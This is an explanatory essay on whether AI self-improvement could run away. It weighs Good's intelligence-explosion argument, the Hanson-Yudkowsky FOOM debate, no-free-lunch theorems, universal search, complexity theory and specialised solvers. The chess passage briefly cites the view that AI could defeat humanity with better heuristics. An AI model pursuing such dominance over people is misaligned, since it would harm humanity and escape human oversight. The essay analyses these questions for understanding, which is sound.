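# Specialised methods or one general algorithm: the case for and against fast AI self-improvement

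## The argument for runaway self-improvement and the reply to it

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to make better AI, which then helps with the next round. Since the 1960s some researchers have expected this loop to run away, taking machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Critics have long replied that useful AI is a collection of specialised methods, that few breakthroughs raise ability in every area at once, and that a machine improving itself would soon run short of improvements it could find. Much of the dispute is about how much each improvement adds to the AI's ability to make further improvements, and how long each round takes.

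An algorithm is a definite list of steps that turns an input into an output. Long division, for example, turns two numbers into a quotient. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good answer quickly but carries no guarantee, such as always taking the road that points most nearly at the destination. That rule works well on a street grid and badly in mountains. It is a domain-specific heuristic because it relies on the structure of one kind of problem. Programmers write some AI systems step by step, but they produce most current ones by training, in which a learning algorithm adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the system does better on examples or in practice. Compute is the calculating power used to train and run a system.

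Proving a theorem or sorting a list is object-level work, meaning work on a task itself. Meta-level work is the search for a better method of solving, learning or searching. A student who memorises French vocabulary is working at the object level. The same student moves to the meta level by spending a month comparing flashcards with reading aloud to see which works better for remembering words. Any better method the student finds will help with German and anatomy as well, but the comparison takes a month and may turn up nothing. Meta-optimisation is this kind of search applied to a machine's own methods.

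### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, sketched the idea in a 1959 report. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes Good's guess that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. A good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could then go to work on designing a better one. The argument took its lasting form in Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

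1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine would be a better designer in its turn, by enough to repeat the gain.
5. There would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

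Good never wrote down step 4. His published paragraph goes straight from step 3 to step 5, with only the word "unquestionably" in place of the missing step.

The first step of the loop is easy to accept. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that if people built a machine that designs better than they do, it can design a machine better than any they could build, and therefore better than itself. This argument does not establish how much better the new machine would be. An explosion requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers named the proportionality thesis and called the most crucial in the argument. It could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent systems need not be better designers, or because returns diminish. To illustrate diminishing returns,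 Chalmers imagined a 10 per cent gain that leads to 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after.

Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how quickly the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than its parent, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as capable as the original machine. If the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves each generation, capability levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so knowing that machines can improve themselves is not enough to predict which will occur.

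Chalmers offered some support for the thesis by arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, seems to determine whether someone can design a computer or nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objected that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and that it gives no reason to expect the same returns many rounds later. It is also not obvious that Turing's advantage was small. The objection seems right, because the example makes one large return believable but does not support expecting a long run of them.

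### FOOM and two weaker claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed Good's sketch into a more specific forecast in late 2008, during an online debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Their posts fill most of a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "FOOM" imitates the sound of something going up all at once. A later review of the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, takes its definition from a passage in which Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". "Local" meant that one AI would get far ahead of everything around it, until it could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

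In the post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expected rapid improvement to come mainly from an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, and called better hardware "in some ways the least interesting factor". Other writers have been less specific about the timing. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, allows anything from minutes to months. FOOM is best understood as the hypothesis that recursive self-improvement would take one system from modest to overwhelming ability within days to months.

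*Hard Takeoff* also argues more generally that AI self-improvement should either peter out or explode. If an investor holds a fixed number of bonds and spends the interest, the total interest collected grows linearly, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the rate of return and *t* is time. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and growth is exponential. Yudkowsky compared past progress to the first case, because human brains stayed much the same while technology improved, and a self-rewriting AI to the second. On this argument, only a finely balanced law of diminishing returns would hold the AI's improvement to a pace that people could follow.

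One commenter on the post pointed out that the equation does not support this, because the rate *m* can take any value. Compound growth at 2 per cent a year satisfies the equation as well as 2 per cent an hour. Closing the loop changes the shape of the curve, but its speed is unknown without an estimate of *m*.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the first nuclear reactor to put the question in a better form. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran their pile in 1942 at *k* = 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Had the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, reached 1.0006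 by themselves, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offered the pile as an illustration, not as evidence about AI, but it separates whether a process grows from how fast it grows, which Good's argument does not distinguish. The same *k* can produce growth rates more than a thousandfold apart, depending on how long each generation takes.

For an AI, *k* is the return on reinvested intelligence, and the delay is the time before one gain can contribute to the next. Building a chip factory takes a long time, while rewriting a program may be quick. FOOM requires high returns, short delays and a single system that keeps most of the benefit. Two weaker claims drop some of these requirements.

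Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. It could spread over many firms and take years, with each laboratory's AI contributing a little to everyone's research. Yudkowsky described a similar idea, which he called "intelligence combustion", and attributed the rough view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In this scenario, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of total progress, and the economy shifts gradually to faster growth. That growth could still be very fast, since Hanson's own forecast had the world economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later became another leading defender of the case for gradual change, but he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra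 Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The other weaker claim is that AI gives a one-off speed-up that fades. AI makes its own developers more productive, which leads to further gains, but each gain is smaller than the last. This happens when *k* stays below one, and the total can still be large. If each gain leads to another half its size, the gains eventually add up to twice the first. If each leads to another nine-tenths its size, they add up to ten times the first. A laboratory could therefore see AI speed up its research a good deal even if the process was going to level off.

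### The reply in four premises

Hanson was one source of the reply. Another was Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar known for devising smart contracts, who argued that specialised programs would beat any general intelligence in economic competition. Hanson's emphasis fell on the "thousands of small insights" that useful tools absorb from a large community of builders and users. Neither set the case out as a formal argument, but together with points that other critics have made it comes to this:

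1. Practical capability consists of many specialised methods.
2. General advances are rare.
3. Meta-optimisation is harder than object-level work.
4. So each round of self-improvement yields less than the last.

The conclusion is that FOOM is unlikely.

If ability is a bundle of domain-specific heuristics, an AI that gets better at chess or protein modelling gains little elsewhere, including at improving AI. A silver-bullet algorithm, a single general method that would raise performance on most tasks at once, would avoid this problem, but under premise 2 we cannot safely count on finding one. The AI could still work on its own process of improvement, which premise 3 is meant to rule out. That leaves only separate improvements, and any sensible searcher would take the easy ones first.

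Yudkowsky stated an extreme version of premise 4 on behalf of its defenders. For many problems in computer science, each further step in performance requires multiplying the computing effort, so an effort *w* yields a gain of only log(*w*). Suppose an AI puts in a million units of work and, taking logarithms to base ten, gains six. Feeding those six back in raises the total effort to 1,000,006 and the gain to about 6.000003, so the feedback loop exists but adds almost nothing.

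A contributor to *Why AI may not foom*, a discussion on LessWrong, reached a similar result from ordinary programming, noting that a program running at 25 per cent of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. This limit holds for a fixed problem, but it applies less to a system that gains new abilities, which is the kind of gain that matters most to Good's argument.

### What the conclusion depends on

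Premise 1 and the conclusion could each be true without the other. Thorstad defends the conclusion without premise 1, granting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level of it. He disputes only the assumption about growth, on the grounds that ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and physical resources run out. Chalmers's version of Good's argument shows how premise 1 could be true and the conclusion false. It replaces general intelligence with any capacity that amplifies itself, such as, he suggests, programming ability. An AI that was good only at writing AI software would fit premise 1, yet its programming ability might still explode. Its other abilities would improve only as far as they depend on programming, which, in Chalmers's example, is more plausible for doing science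 than for being happy.

Premise 2 is also unnecessary, because general advances might come often but each bring less than the one before, or take months of training to test. The rarity of general advances is only limited reassurance, because FOOM may need just one sufficiently large advance. The historical rate of advances also reflects the pace of human researchers, which would change under the FOOM hypothesis.

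Premise 4 depends on whether the difficulty of the next improvement rises faster than the ability of the system looking for it. Premise 3 does not settle this, because a fixed gap in difficulty between the two levels is compatible with either answer. Meta-optimisation could be very hard but no harder in the tenth round than in the first, in which case every round would be slow but the gains would not shrink. It could also be easy at the start and still run into diminishing returns.

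The reply depends on a strong form of premise 4. If the first round again brings a 10 per cent gain, and each later round's percentage gain is 99 per cent of the previous one, returns diminish as the premise requires, but the process still levels off at about 17,000 times its starting point. Chalmers had already argued that the proportionality thesis need not hold for ever, only for some class of systems and for enough rounds, say a hundred, to reach superintelligence. For the reply to work, returns therefore have to fall early and steeply. Evidence that they must eventually fall, for instance because physics limits computation, does not weaken the case for FOOM.

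Someone who gives up premise 4 can still doubt FOOM, because each round of improvement may take too long or competitors may copy the gains before one system gets far ahead. Hanson relied on the second kind of reason in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, where he thought it "quite unlikely" that one team's new architecture could take it from tiny to world-dominating within a few weeks. But these are reasons to doubt only that FOOM would be fast and confined to one system. A whole industry could still undergo self-sustaining acceleration, and even steady growth can be fast by historical standards. In Thorstad's example, a quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty.

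## What a general-purpose algorithm could be

Nobody can test the claim that silver-bullet algorithms are rare without first settling what would count as one. People use "general algorithm" for at least four different things:

- A universal search procedure is one fixed program that can solve any problem in a very broad class by working through possible methods until one succeeds.
- A common format is a single type of problem into which people can translate many others, so that a fast method for it would serve them all.
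- A general learner is a compact learning method that acquires skill in many domains from data or practice.
- A broadly competent system is a finished system that does well at many kinds of task, whatever it has inside. It may rely on one method or on thousands.

A proof that one of these is impossible does not necessarily rule out the others. A doctor who cooks, drives and plays the piano is broadly competent, yet cannot quickly find the shortest route through a thousand cities. Computer scientists have had a universal search procedure since 1973, but it has not led to a broadly competent system.

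### No free lunch

The best-known theorem against general methods comes from David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved in 1997 that all search algorithms do equally well on average over every possible problem. The problems are all the functions that assign a value from a finite set to each of a finite number of points. A search algorithm evaluates the function at one point at a time and never repeats a point. If every function has equal weight, any two such algorithms have the same chance of producing any particular sequence of values, so they have the same average score on any measure of success that depends only on those values.

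A year earlier, Wolpert had published a companion result about learning. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), the result is that every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples over all possible yes/no classification problems.

An example with three points, A, B and C, shows why. Each point is labelled yes or no, so there are eight possible functions. Suppose a learner is given the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. One simple rule predicts that C will match B, and another predicts that it will differ.

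| A | B | C | "C matches B" | "C differs from B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |

Each rule is right four times out of eight. A cleverer rule would do no better, because every pair of labels at A and B fits exactly two functions, one with yes at C and one with no. Similarly, the order in which you check the points makes no difference when you are searching for a yes. Whichever point you check first, four of the eight functions have a yes there. Of the other four, two have a yes at the second point you check, one has a yes only at the last point, and one has no yes.

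All this depends on counting the eight functions equally. Suppose instead that the points lie in a row and the label changes at most once along it. This excludes only two functions, no-yes-no and yes-no-yes. The rule that C matches B is then right on four of the remaining six, twice as many as the opposite rule.

In a late 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, used the theorem to argue that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He wrote that no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems, so intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He added that every intelligent system we know is highly specialised, including the octopus, whose intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being an octopus". The blog post *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017) reprints the passage.

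Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world is far more orderly than a random choice among all possible worlds. Human brains work on the Moon, though nobody evolved there, because the Moon is enough like the Earth for past experience to remain a guide. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin whose reaction MIRI quoted, called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign". Chollet's argument would also rule out differences in ability that already exist. Only physicists have built reactors, even though they do no better than octopuses when averaged over all possible problems.

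Goldblum and colleagues expressed this reply mathematically using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given piece of data. A million zeros in a row have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A long string of random bits can almost never be produced by a program much shorter than itself. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter will produce it is at most about one in 500,000, however long the string. An average over all possible datasets is therefore mostly an average over data without any pattern, from which no method could learn anything.

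The same reasoning gives a test for real data. If a model predicts labels better than chance, one can store the model and a list of corrections instead of the labels. If these take less space than the raw labels, the labels have a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues ran this test with neural networks on two standard image collections and rejected the hypothesis that the labels were random with extremely high confidence. Labels in most of the data tables they tried also compressed well.

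A general learner needs more than this, because each problem might have a different kind of pattern. To test whether problems share structure, Goldblum and colleagues gave networks designed for images tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, laid out as pictures. The networks still generalised well, even though the tables have no spatial structure. People had collected all of these datasets hoping to predict something from them, so the sample favours data with patterns. But the dispute over AI is also about problems that people hope to solve.

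This reply does not apply to another no-free-lunch theorem. For every learner, there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly, so every learner has weak spots. A learner can still be good at most tasks people care about. It can even consist of many specialised learners and a rule for choosing among them. Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing by performance on held-out examples had little downside, even with a large number of candidates. Chollet's remark about the octopus does not depend on the theorem and should be judged as an observation about how far the skills of actual systems extend.

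### Universal search

Leonid Levin published a universal search procedure in 1973. It works on any problem whose solutions a computer can check. Finding the two factors of 8,051 is an example, since multiplying two candidates shows whether they are right. Every program is a string of bits, so a computer can list all possible programs in order of length and run them:

1. Write a checker for the problem.
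2. In round *k*, run every program of length *m*, up to *k* bits, for 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ steps. In round 10, an 8-bit program gets 4 steps and a 3-bit program gets 128.
3. Pass everything the programs output to the checker.
4. Stop if the checker accepts an answer. Otherwise go on to round *k* + 1, which doubles every program's time.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. With a suitable way of encoding programs, round *k* takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total. A program of *m* bits that needs *t* steps, including the check, therefore gets enough time once a round allows about 2ᵐ × *t* steps, and all the earlier rounds together take fewer steps than that one. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) accordingly gives the bound as 2ᵐ × *t*, where *m* and *t* are those of the fastest program for the problem, even if nobody has written or thought of that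 program.

The factor 2ᵐ is the same however large the problem is. Complexity theorists usually ignore such constants because they study how running time grows, and by that standard Levin search is optimal. In practice the constant makes it useless. Even a 100-bit program, which is about 13 characters of text and shorter than most useful programs, gives a factor of about 10³⁰. If that program solves a problem in a millionth of a second, Levin search needs roughly three million times the age of the universe.

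Marcus Hutter extended the idea in 2002 to any well-defined problem, including those whose answers can't be checked quickly. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* uses proofs in place of the checker. It starts from a program, possibly a very slow one, that defines the problem. It then searches for proofs that other programs compute the same function within a stated time limit, and runs the one with the shortest time limit for the given input.

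For large enough inputs, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose speed anyone could prove, if the time limits are quick to calculate. The exponential factors are in the overheads instead. According to Chedid, the time spent calculating the time limits includes a factor of 40 times 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time limit. The time spent finding the proof grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. A formal proof that a useful program is correct can easily run to thousands of bits, which makes this constant far larger than 2¹⁰⁰. The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the change will help, relies on the same kind of proof search.

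So a general-purpose algorithm has existed in mathematical form for half a century, with little effect on practice. Its constant slowdown would be much smaller if the searcher started with a stock of good subroutines. If these shortened the description of the right program from 100 bits to 20, the slowdown would fall from 10³⁰ to about a million. Almost all the difference between a hopeless search and a feasible one comes from knowing which programs are worth trying. A general learner can get that knowledge from data, which makes it a better candidate for a practical general-purpose algorithm than universal search by itself.

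Some problems have no fastest algorithm, so even an unlimited search could not find one. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for any chosen rate of improvement, there is a problem where every program can be beaten by another program that is faster by that much on all but a finite number of inputs. The improvement could be from *t* steps to the logarithm of *t*. The faster program can be beaten in the same way, and so on without end.

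Blum's theorem supports endless self-improvement less than it first appears to. Hutter notes that no program could generate the sequence of faster and faster programs, and that the programs in it keep getting longer. Blum also constructed the theorem's problems for the proof, and they do not resemble practical tasks. Endless speedup is impossible where a computer can check the answers, because no program can beat Levin search by more than a constant factor once the time for checking is counted.

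### One format for thousands of problems

A common format has had much more practical success. Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a fast method can check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group of 300.

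A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP has a fast translation into it. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions. Colouring a map with three colours, so that no neighbours match, can be translated into SAT by giving each country three variables, one each for red, green and blue. One condition for each country requires at least one of its variables to be true. For each border, three more conditions, one per colour, require that the two neighbours do not both have that colour. A map with 50 countries and 100 borders becomes 150 variables and 350 conditions, and any solution gives a valid colouring.

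Similar translations connect tens of thousands of problems, including Fortnow's group of friends and the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. If one of them has a fast algorithm, they all do. An algorithm that was also fast in practice would break much of today's cryptography, and Fortnow thinks it would help to cure diseases. It could search for mathematical proofs, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly. It could also learn from data by finding the smallest network of logic gates that fits a set of examples. Building a general learner from it would take little extra work, so it would be the closest thing to a silver bullet in computer science.

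Whether a fast algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which Fortnow described as still open on 3 December 2026. Two days later, *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rejected Ziad Ramadan's new claim to have proved that P = NP. A computer proof checker accepts Ramadan's theorems, but they do not imply that P = NP, and the solver that comes with them returned "UNDECIDED" on small puzzles that have no solution.

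Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, had just released AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the version of the question for algebraic formulas. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this version concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that some terms of the determinant have minus signs. Yet the determinant needs only a moderate number of additions and multiplications, and the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

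An answer to P versus NP might change little in practice. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method for solving a standard form of SAT in time that grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of the method without human input.

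OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at about the same time. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do anything new. The algorithm disproves a hypothesis on which theorists had based many other results, but it will not solve any problem faster in practice.

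Fortnow points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. He adds that even if P and NP differ, SAT programs and neural networks may work well on the problems we care about.

### The argument from computational complexity

Some critics have gone further and concluded from this theory that the hardness of computational problems rules out an intelligence explosion. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. He calculated that if the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

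Naam's figure of 70 per cent does not follow. Suppose that designing a machine of intelligence *J* takes effort *J*², and that the effort a designer can make is proportional to its intelligence. A team of intelligence 1 that built a machine of intelligence 2 must have made an effort of 4. The machine is twice as intelligent as the team, so it can make an effort of 8 and build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. Naam's figure, which is √2 divided by 2, is right only if the team could have built nothing more intelligent than itself.

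Later gains shrink in Naam's model, and intelligence levels off at 4, but that ceiling assumes fixed resources. If a hundred times as much computing power allows a hundred times the effort, the ceiling is a hundred times higher. Naam also assumes the squared difficulty, which doesn't follow from any theorem of complexity theory.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern reconstructed the general argument as a chain of claims and considered every one doubtful or false. According to the argument, most tasks that require intelligence are NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) or harder. Agents can supposedly solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent handles cases only slightly larger than its rivals do. The argument concludes that these cases bring only slightly larger rewards, and that such small gains have small consequences even in the long run.

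In complexity theory, "hard" usually means hard to solve exactly in the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but programs have found optimal tours of up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. SAT programs have solved planning problems with more than 90 million clauses, because the cases that come up in practice are often much easier than the worst ones. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees poorly to follow.

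Approximation also has limits. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that, for many optimisation problems, the theorem makes it NP-hard to guarantee even slightly better approximations than a standard technique already gives. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard technique guarantees about 88 per cent of the maximum, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. But this theorem, too, is about the worst case, and a program may do much better than 88 per cent on the networks it is given in practice. The theorem weakens Gwern's reply only where the program faces the hardest cases, whether by chance or because an adversary chose them.

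Gwern also pointed out that two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in speed, because one has better code or specialised hardware. If the running time is *n*², a machine a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times larger in the same time, but if it is 2ⁿ, the extra speed adds only about ten to *n*. The critics are therefore right that extra speed helps little with problems that really require exponential search.

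Even a small lead can decide a contest. Gwern compared the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, with the 2016 rating of the program Komodo. Carlsen's 2882 against Komodo's 3358 gives Komodo an expected score of about 94 per cent per game. If one treats that as its chance of winning and ignores draws, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Chess on boards of growing size is at least as hard as anything in NP, but programs can still beat humans, who face the same difficulty. Gwern quotes Aaronson making the same point about robots, which would "merely need to be smarter than us" to defeat humanity, with better imperfect heuristics than ours.

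The chess figures show what an AI with a modest lead could do to its rivals, but not how quickly the lead would grow. That depends on how fast designing a better AI gets harder. Complexity theory has no theorem about this, because nobody has defined "design a better AI" as a problem with a measurable input size.

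## The claim that useful AI is a collection of specialised methods

Defenders of the first premise have argued more from history and economics than from theorems. Nick Szabo pointed out in 2011 that computers took over mental work one operation at a time. Mechanical calculators did arithmetic, vacuum-tube circuits did logic, the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s did accounting and linear algebra, and later machines did typesetting. Each of these abilities grew exponentially for a time, but intelligence in general did not. In 1900 people considered mental arithmetic one of the main signs of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of additions for every one that a person does, and hardly anyone considers them intelligent because of it.

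Szabo expected this pattern to continue because of the division of labour. In Adam Smith's pin factory, ten workers who divided the steps among themselves made about 48,000 pins a day, when a person working alone might not have made twenty. Smith added that the division of labour grows with the size of the market. Szabo thought the same would happen with software, until there were quadrillions of kinds of specialised program. He expected a general intelligence, if anyone built one, to lose to a purpose-built program in every trade. Machines would gradually take over almost all intellectual work, he thought, but no single machine would become far more capable than the rest.

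The comparison with human workers is weaker than it looks. Surgeons rarely practise law as well, mainly because each training takes years and nobody can copy it from one person to another. A company can train one program in both subjects and run as many copies as it likes. Only the point about running costs still holds. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers with far less electricity than a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), so a buyer who needs only multiplication will choose the calculator. The history is also weaker evidence than Szabo suggested, because in 2011 programmers had no general machine to sell, so buyers had never been able to choose one over specialised programs.

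Szabo also argued from computer science, using AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. Even the time-limited version of AIXI needs exponential computing time, as Levin search does. This is a good reason to dismiss a general learner that starts from nothing, but not one already trained on a large part of what people have written.

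### Content and architecture

Robin Hanson also doubted that a general method would matter much, but for different reasons. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary of his position after he debated Yudkowsky at a private event in 2011, Hanson assumed that superintelligent machines would exist and have broad abilities. He expected those abilities to come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". Mental content is the knowledge and skills a system has learned. The method of learning them is part of the system's architecture, its general design for thinking, and Hanson expected improvements in architecture to add little.

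Hanson relied partly on research that attributes most of the economic value of innovation to many small improvements. Recent successes in AI seemed to fit this pattern. Cheaper hardware had let programmers run old methods with more computing power, and Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, combined many small contributions. Hanson also cited Doug Lenat, whose program Eurisko had searched for new heuristics around 1980. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn. Lenat then built Cyc, a very large store of common-sense knowledge, to fill that gap.

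Lenat's experience with Cyc is weak support for Hanson's theory. Cyc had a great deal of content by 2011 and, as Hanson admitted, "still doesn't learn fast". It may have had too little content or the wrong kind, but then it doesn't support the theory either. And if Lenat was right that knowledge speeds up learning, knowledge can grow like the reinvested interest in Yudkowsky's example, without any change of architecture. A reader of Hanson's post similarly objected that even if progress consists of small insights, a machine researcher might produce ten or a hundred times as many a week as the best human. Hanson's evidence therefore counts against an explosion set off by one great discovery, but not against one driven by many small discoveries made quickly.

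Szabo's claim is about how abilities are divided among machines, while Hanson's is about what those abilities consist of. A single machine with an enormous store of knowledge about everything would surprise Szabo but not Hanson. A new design that learned any trade from a handful of examples would surprise Hanson, though Szabo could still expect specialists to undersell it. Learned content also carries over between tasks, unlike Szabo's separate operations. For example, a system that has learned to read English can use that ability in both law and medicine.

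### Solvers built from many tricks

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from conventional software for hard mathematical problems. Integer programming is the problem of choosing whole-number quantities, such as how many lorries to send on each route, to minimise a cost within a set of limits. The standard approach first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much easier. If the answer calls for 2.5 lorries, the solver splits the problem into two cases, at most 2 and at least 3, and repeats the process on each. It drops a case when even the best fractional answer there is worse than a whole-number solution it has already found.

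Practical solvers also simplify the problem before starting and add cutting planes, which are extra limits that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. In 2004 Robert Bixby and colleagues, who developed the commercial solver CPLEX, measured the effect of these additions by switching them off. Without any cutting planes, the solver took about 54 times as long on average. Without the initial simplification, it took about 11 times as long. The solver had eight families of cutting planes. Removing only the most valuable family made it take about 2.5 times as long, while removing any one of three others changed the time by 4 per cent or less.

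If the eight families worked independently, their separate effects would multiply to a factor of about ten, not 54. The gap exists because when one family is missing, the others make up for part of its effect. This roughly matches Hanson's picture of many contributions, very unequal in size, that people accumulated over decades. But airlines, steelworks and sports leagues all use the same solvers, because their problems can all be written as integer programs and the tricks exploit the structure of that format.

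SAT solvers are similar, although most of the successful ones share a core method called clause learning. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which choices were responsible and adds a condition that forbids that combination. Programmers have added rules to this core for picking the next variable, restarting the search and simplifying the conditions. The resulting solvers fall somewhere between a single general method and a collection of unrelated ones.

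No solver is best on every problem, so combining several can help. Suppose solver A takes 1 second on one problem and 1,000 seconds on another, and solver B does the reverse. A program that switches rapidly between them, giving each half of the processor's time, finishes each problem in 2 seconds.

| Method | First problem | Second problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A alone | 1 s | 1,000 s | 1,001 s |
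| Solver B alone | 1,000 s | 1 s | 1,001 s |
| Both, sharing the processor | 2 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| A perfect choice each time | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |

The specialised solvers do all the solving here, but the program that runs them performs better than either one alone, and it contains no information about either problem. This method gets slower as the collection grows. With a thousand solvers sharing the processor, each problem takes 1,000 seconds, and solver A alone would do better. A large collection is therefore useful only to someone who can tell which solvers to try. Levin search extends the idea of sharing the processor to every possible program, with the results already described.

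Lin Xu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia developed SATzilla, which learns to choose a solver for each problem. It measures features of the problem, such as the ratio of conditions to variables, and uses records of earlier runs to predict which solver will be fastest. It won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. A later version solved about 75 per cent of the industrial problems from the 2011 competition, compared with 72 per cent for the winning entry. On problems that people had deliberately crafted to be difficult, it solved 66 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the winner. Choosing the best entry for every problem would have solved about 85 and 76 per cent respectively. Xu and colleagues also found that the solvers that added most to SATzilla were often not the best overall, but unusual ones that could solve problems on which all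 the others failed.

### A general system that owns the tools

SATzilla suggests an answer to Szabo's market argument, one that a participant in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Nick Szabo* put forward in 2012. A general AI does not have to compete with specialised programs, because it can use them or write new ones, just as a building contractor does not have to lay bricks better than a bricklayer. If the general system is better than people at choosing tools, it can make money in a market where specialised programs do nearly all the work.

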